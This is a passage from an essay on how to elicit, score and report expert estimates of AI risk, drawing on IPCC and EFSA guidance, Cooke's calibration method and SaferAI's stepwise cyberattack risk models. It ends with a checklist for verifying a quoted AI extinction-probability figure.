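EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also allows quicker methods, but it always requires a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence and a record of the experts' reasoning. Few AI surveys meet all of these conditions. The typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey spent 16 minutes on it, with no training and no joint review of the evidence.

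AI surveys could adopt a reporting rule from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is a probability, so "very unlikely" means 0–10%. Confidence describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and readers shouldn't interpret it as a probability. One can say with high confidence that a fair-looking coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even if it has never been tossed. Someone who says 50% about a question they know nothing about has low confidence, and the guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance.

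Authors should give the probability of an event only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If a process is poorly understood, they should describe the evidence and agreement in words and explain what the answer depends on. Under this rule, a climate-style report on AI would probably describe the evidence on extinction as limited and the agreement as low, rather than print "5%" as the probability.

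That wouldn't mean the risk is negligible. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to cover improbable outcomes with severe consequences, in words if they have no reliable numbers. The IPCC's standard phrases would be a poor choice for this, though, because they would make the estimates sound reassuring. The AI researchers' 5% would become "very unlikely" and the superforecasters' 0.38% "exceptionally unlikely".

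### What carries over to AI

Organisers of AI surveys could start testing their respondents' forecasting now by asking about benchmark scores, company revenues and data-centre construction, where answers can be checked within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panels many such questions. If AI Impacts added ten of them to its survey, readers could see whether respondents who put the chance of extinction at 5% or 50% give realistic ranges for next year. Publishing respondents' accuracy scores would be useful even if the survey did not weight answers by them.

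The questions would have to cover different subjects. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that Cooke's score can give well-calibrated experts low scores if one surprise affects many answers at once. In some simulations, up to 68% of these experts fell below the 5% level. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix this. In Calleo's model, if the gaps between the truth and what the expert expected have a correlation of at least 0.25 for every pair of questions, any number of questions is worth at most about 15 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about seven.

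Results on different AI benchmarks are probably correlated, so a forecaster who wrongly predicted ten of them in 2025 may have made only one mistake. Adding questions about regulation, accidents and public opinion would make a forecaster's record a better test of their judgement.

A good score still wouldn't show that an expert can judge the risk of extinction. The test questions are about quantities that will soon be known, and none is about a single event that, like extinction, either happens or doesn't.

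Cooke himself has set limits on what experts can usefully estimate. In Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, an ideal subject is how poisonous a new substance is to people. Nobody can ethically measure this, but scientists could in principle, and they may have data from other species. The behaviour of a god is an unsuitable subject because there is no relevant science or measurement. Extinction by AI is between the two. Researchers can measure how current models behave, but Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

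### Breaking AI risk into steps

A more promising use of these methods is to ask experts narrower questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks built by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

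In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 20%, the damage would more than double, to about $20.7 million. An expert asked to estimate the total effect directly could easily miss this.

The team first estimated each factor for attacks made without AI, using case studies and data on past attacks. It then asked experts how the factors would change if AI could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, the team asked for the probability that each stage would succeed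 if the previous one had, and multiplied the answers.

This takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates per round for one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five different experts and one human expert look for implausible answers.

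On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had doubts about simulated experts but wanted to find out whether they could work, because real experts are scarce and expensive. The participants also left open whether superforecasters can judge how much a specific AI skill helps with a specific step of an attack.

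Some human answers were odd too. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI. Murray and colleagues weighted all the experts equally and had no test questions to score them on. They checked whether experts further from the group's view gave wider ranges, and some did, but the whole group could still be wrong.

The models estimated that the AI of the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but the models can already help locate disagreements. Two experts who disagree about the total damage can check whether they differ on the number of attackers or on their success rate, then look for data on that. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that such predictions can fail visibly. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise, researchers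 can find the mistake.

This is easier for some risks than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on hacking can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons mostly have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control over AI as well. The hacking incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the early steps of losing control, but none about the last ones. A stepwise model of extinction would still contain guesses, though readers could see which steps were guesses.

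Spelling out how risks combine also helps identify estimates that may be inconsistent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which experts gave each of 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but it would be worth asking the same experts whether they believe it is anywhere near 70%.

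### How to check a claim

Most people who come across an expert estimate can't run their own study, but they can check the estimate. Suppose a legislator's aide finds this sentence in a draft speech: "AI researchers say there is a 14% chance that AI will wipe out humanity."

1. Find the original question. The aide should follow the citations back to the questionnaire, since news reports often shorten it. This figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If there is no questionnaire, the figure may be one person's opinion, and the speech should name that person.
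2. Count who answered it. The number that matters is how many people answered this question, which was 655, and not the 2,778 who took part in the survey. About 15% of the researchers it reached responded.
3. Identify the summary. The 14% is a mean, and the median was 5%. In other cases the figure turns out to be a share of respondents and not a probability at all.
4. Compare the outcome and time span with those in the speech, and with the measure it supports. The question covered 100 years. If the speech is about a bill on cyberattacks, an estimate of extinction is the wrong evidence, however good the survey was.
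5. Look for other framings. Other versions of the question in the same survey produced means from 9% to 19%, and superforecasters in 2022 gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100.
6. Identify the funders and interests. Open Philanthropy, which also funds work to reduce AI risk, paid for the survey. That is a reason to read the wording carefully but not to ignore the result. The aide should check the interests of the survey's critics in the same way.
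7. Ask whether the decision would change within the plausible range. If a measure is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1%, it passes with every figure in this list. If it needs a risk of 3%, it passes with the researchers' mean and median but fails with the superforecasters' estimate, and the legislator has to decide whom to believe.

The first four checks take about an hour if the speech names its source, because the answers are usually in the methods section and the main results table. Checking the funding statement takes a few more minutes. A thorough search for other surveys can take a day. The last check can take weeks, because it requires estimates of what the measure costs and how much it reduces the risk.

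After an hour, the aide could already replace the sentence with a better one: "In a 2023 survey, which about 15% of the invited researchers answered, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within a century."

For a quick version of the last check, the aide can ask the legislator whether they would still support the measure if the risk were a tenth as high. If so, the speech may not need a number.
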